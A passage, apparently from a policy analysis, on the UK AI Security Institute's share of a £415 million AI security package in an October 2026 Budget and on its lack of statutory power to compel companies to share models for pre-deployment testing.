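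Neither AFP nor *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, gives the period that the £120 million covers. The money would almost triple the institute's funding if it all came in one year, or add about 60 per cent to its annual budget if spread over three. Either would be a large increase for an organisation with just over 100 technical staff.

The money was part of a £415 million package for AI security in the Budget of 28 October.

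| Recipient | Amount | Share of the package |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £120 million | 29% |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million | 40% |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | 17% |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | 14% |

About 71 per cent of the package went to other bodies, whose projects mostly serve a different purpose from UK AISI's. The institute still received nearly twice its annual budget, so the split does not show that ministers had lost confidence in it. UK AISI finds out what models can do, but it does not repair hospital computers or track outbreaks of disease. Once its tests had shown that models could attack weak networks, the government needed to spend money on defending those networks.

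Defence had also become urgent. On 22 October, two days before ministers outlined the package, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. More institute research on model ability would have done little to help them in that emergency.

Biosecurity received more money than either the institute or cyber defence. The new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, whereas UK AISI studies whether models could help someone create one. Their work overlaps, though. Two days before the Budget, the institute published studies of how easily coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools and of whether removing dangerous material from training data makes open biological models safer. The lab could use such findings, but it might also compete with the institute for a small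 number of specialists.

The biosecurity initiative will also receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than its public funding. American officials had recently asked both companies to hold back models from Britain, so this support may be less dependable than public money. The government already relies on these companies for testing, and will now rely on them for biosecurity defences too.

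In the same Budget, the government gave another £23 million to an AI Economics Institute. UK AISI had included changes in the labour market among the risks it covered in 2025, and later ran a pilot study of whether AI makes workers more productive. Ministers may see less need for UK AISI to do such work now that there is a separate institute for economics. When UK AISI stopped working on bias, Peter Kyle cited a plan to build a British market for checking that AI is fit to use. That plan had no dedicated funding, according to techUK.

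### The missing law

Labour had planned a law that could have protected the institute's access better than goodwill did. The party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said he would make their voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a public body at arm's length from ministers.

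By July 2025 the government was no longer committing to this. When an MP asked that month whether ministers planned to give the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a DSIT minister, did not say yes or no. She replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). This approach suits a medical or financial product but does not give the institute a right to see a model that no one in Britain is using yet.

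In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan answered a question about compulsory pre-deployment testing by pointing to the institute's voluntary work with developers (Narayan, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*). MPs were still asking about the missing AI bill in a May 2026 debate recorded by Westminster Brief, in which the minister praised the institute as one of the only laboratories in the world to work with all the leading companies before they released their models. Voluntary access was then at its strongest, which made a law seem less necessary, but less than four months later Anthropic left the institute out.

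By November 2026 the AI Security Institute still had no power to compel companies to share models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that only legislation could change this. Its website describes it as a directorate of a government department, so it is not a separate legal body. Burnham could decide to move it to the Cabinet Office without an act of Parliament, and a later prime minister could merge it with another body or change its remit in the same way.

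A statute would make such changes harder and could oblige companies that sell AI in Britain to submit models for testing. It would be less effective against the American government, which can restrict exports of a model, as it did in June. A company facing contradictory orders might obey its own government and delay its British launch. A legal duty would have been most useful when the company itself chose to refuse, as may have happened with Mythos 5.1.
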